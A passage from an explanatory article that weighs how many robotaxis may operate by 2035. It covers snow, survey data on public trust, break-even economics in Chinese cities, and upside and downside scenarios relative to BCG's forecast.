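Most of Waymo's cars are in places with little snow, such as Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco. Snow hides lane markings, covers sensors and lengthens braking distances, and BCG lists favourable weather among the things that make a city suitable. This winter will be the first in which the public can ride with Waymo in Denver, so there should soon be better evidence. Pony.ai kept its cars running through a snowstorm in Beijing in March 2026, which suggests that winter is manageable. But if a company has to stop its cars on the snowiest days, people will still need human drivers when demand is highest.

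#### Public trust

In a BCG survey of more than 9,000 people, around 60% of Chinese consumers were open to using a robotaxi, compared with 30% to 35% in the United States and Europe. BCG expects the share to rise to about 60% in the United States by around 2030 and to more than 45% in Europe. But in 2025 the American Automobile Association found that only 13% of American drivers would trust a self-driving car enough to ride in one. Much of the gap is probably because people can be open to using a robotaxi without yet trusting one.

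Low trust shouldn't limit the number of passengers for some time. If a third of the adults in a large city are willing to ride, they far outnumber the people its robotaxis can carry today. Trust matters sooner in politics, because people who would never take a robotaxi still vote and share the street with robotaxis.

#### Demand outside rich cities

A robotaxi saves the cost of a driver, so it saves least where drivers earn little. BCG thinks robotaxis may become viable in emerging economies only after 2040.

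Even within China, a robotaxi that breaks even in one city might not in another. Pony.ai's cars in Shenzhen were each taking in 338 yuan a day when the company announced that they had broken even. In Shantou, a poorer city in the same province, the average ride-hailing car takes in 236 yuan. A robotaxi with Shenzhen's costs would have to earn 43% more than that to break even. It could work longer hours than a human driver, but it would have to find passengers at quiet times.

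Demand could limit the fleet even across China as a whole. At 20 rides a day each, the 850,000 cars in BCG's base scenario would provide 17 million rides a day, more than half of the country's daily ride-hailing orders in May 2026. Robotaxis could also take passengers from ordinary taxis, and lower fares would lead people to travel more. The forecast is possible, but robotaxis would have to take over much of the market, not just a profitable part of it.

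### Could growth be faster than forecast?

Some of these limits are already easing. Waymo opened its Los Angeles service to the public in November 2024 and had more than 900 cars there by September 2026. Even if it started with 200, it added nearly 400 a year, well above BCG's typical pace. Waymo also grew from five public service areas at the end of 2025 to about 15 by the following September. Much of the preparation had begun earlier, but the expansion shows that a company can open many cities at once.

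The World Economic Forum said two developments could make its forecast too low. One was a massive injection of funding, and Waymo has since raised $16 billion from investors on top of its $5 billion loan. The other was a technical breakthrough, such as a Level 4 system that works without detailed maps. No company has shown such a system at scale, but AI is improving quickly, and software that needs less local preparation would shorten the slowest part of opening a city. According to Malinga, Berg Insight also thinks end-to-end AI could reduce the engineering needed for each new market. BCG already expects the cost of entering a city to fall by about half over the next decade.

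Rules could also loosen. Congress could pass the higher exemption cap in the SELF DRIVE Act, and other Chinese cities could follow Shenzhen in relaxing limits on where robotaxis may go. A good safety record would make such changes easier.

The largest surprise could come from privately owned cars. If Tesla or another carmaker achieved Level 4 in cars it had already sold, owners could rent them out as robotaxis, and the fleet could grow by millions without anyone building a new car. Musk predicted this years ago, and the prediction's record is a good reason to give it a low probability. But it is still possible, and a forecast based on opening depots city by city would not include it.

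The fleet could also be much smaller if there is a serious accident. BCG says that a single major incident could delay expansion by years. If the fleet stopped growing for two years and then returned to the base scenario's 67% a year, it would reach only about 475,000 by 2035. That is well below the bottom of BCG's range, so the range doesn't fully account for this risk. Growth of 40% a year from the end of 2026, still very fast for most industries, would produce only about 290,000 robotaxis.

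About a million robotaxis in 2035 is a reasonable central guess, but anything from 300,000 to 3 million seems plausible.
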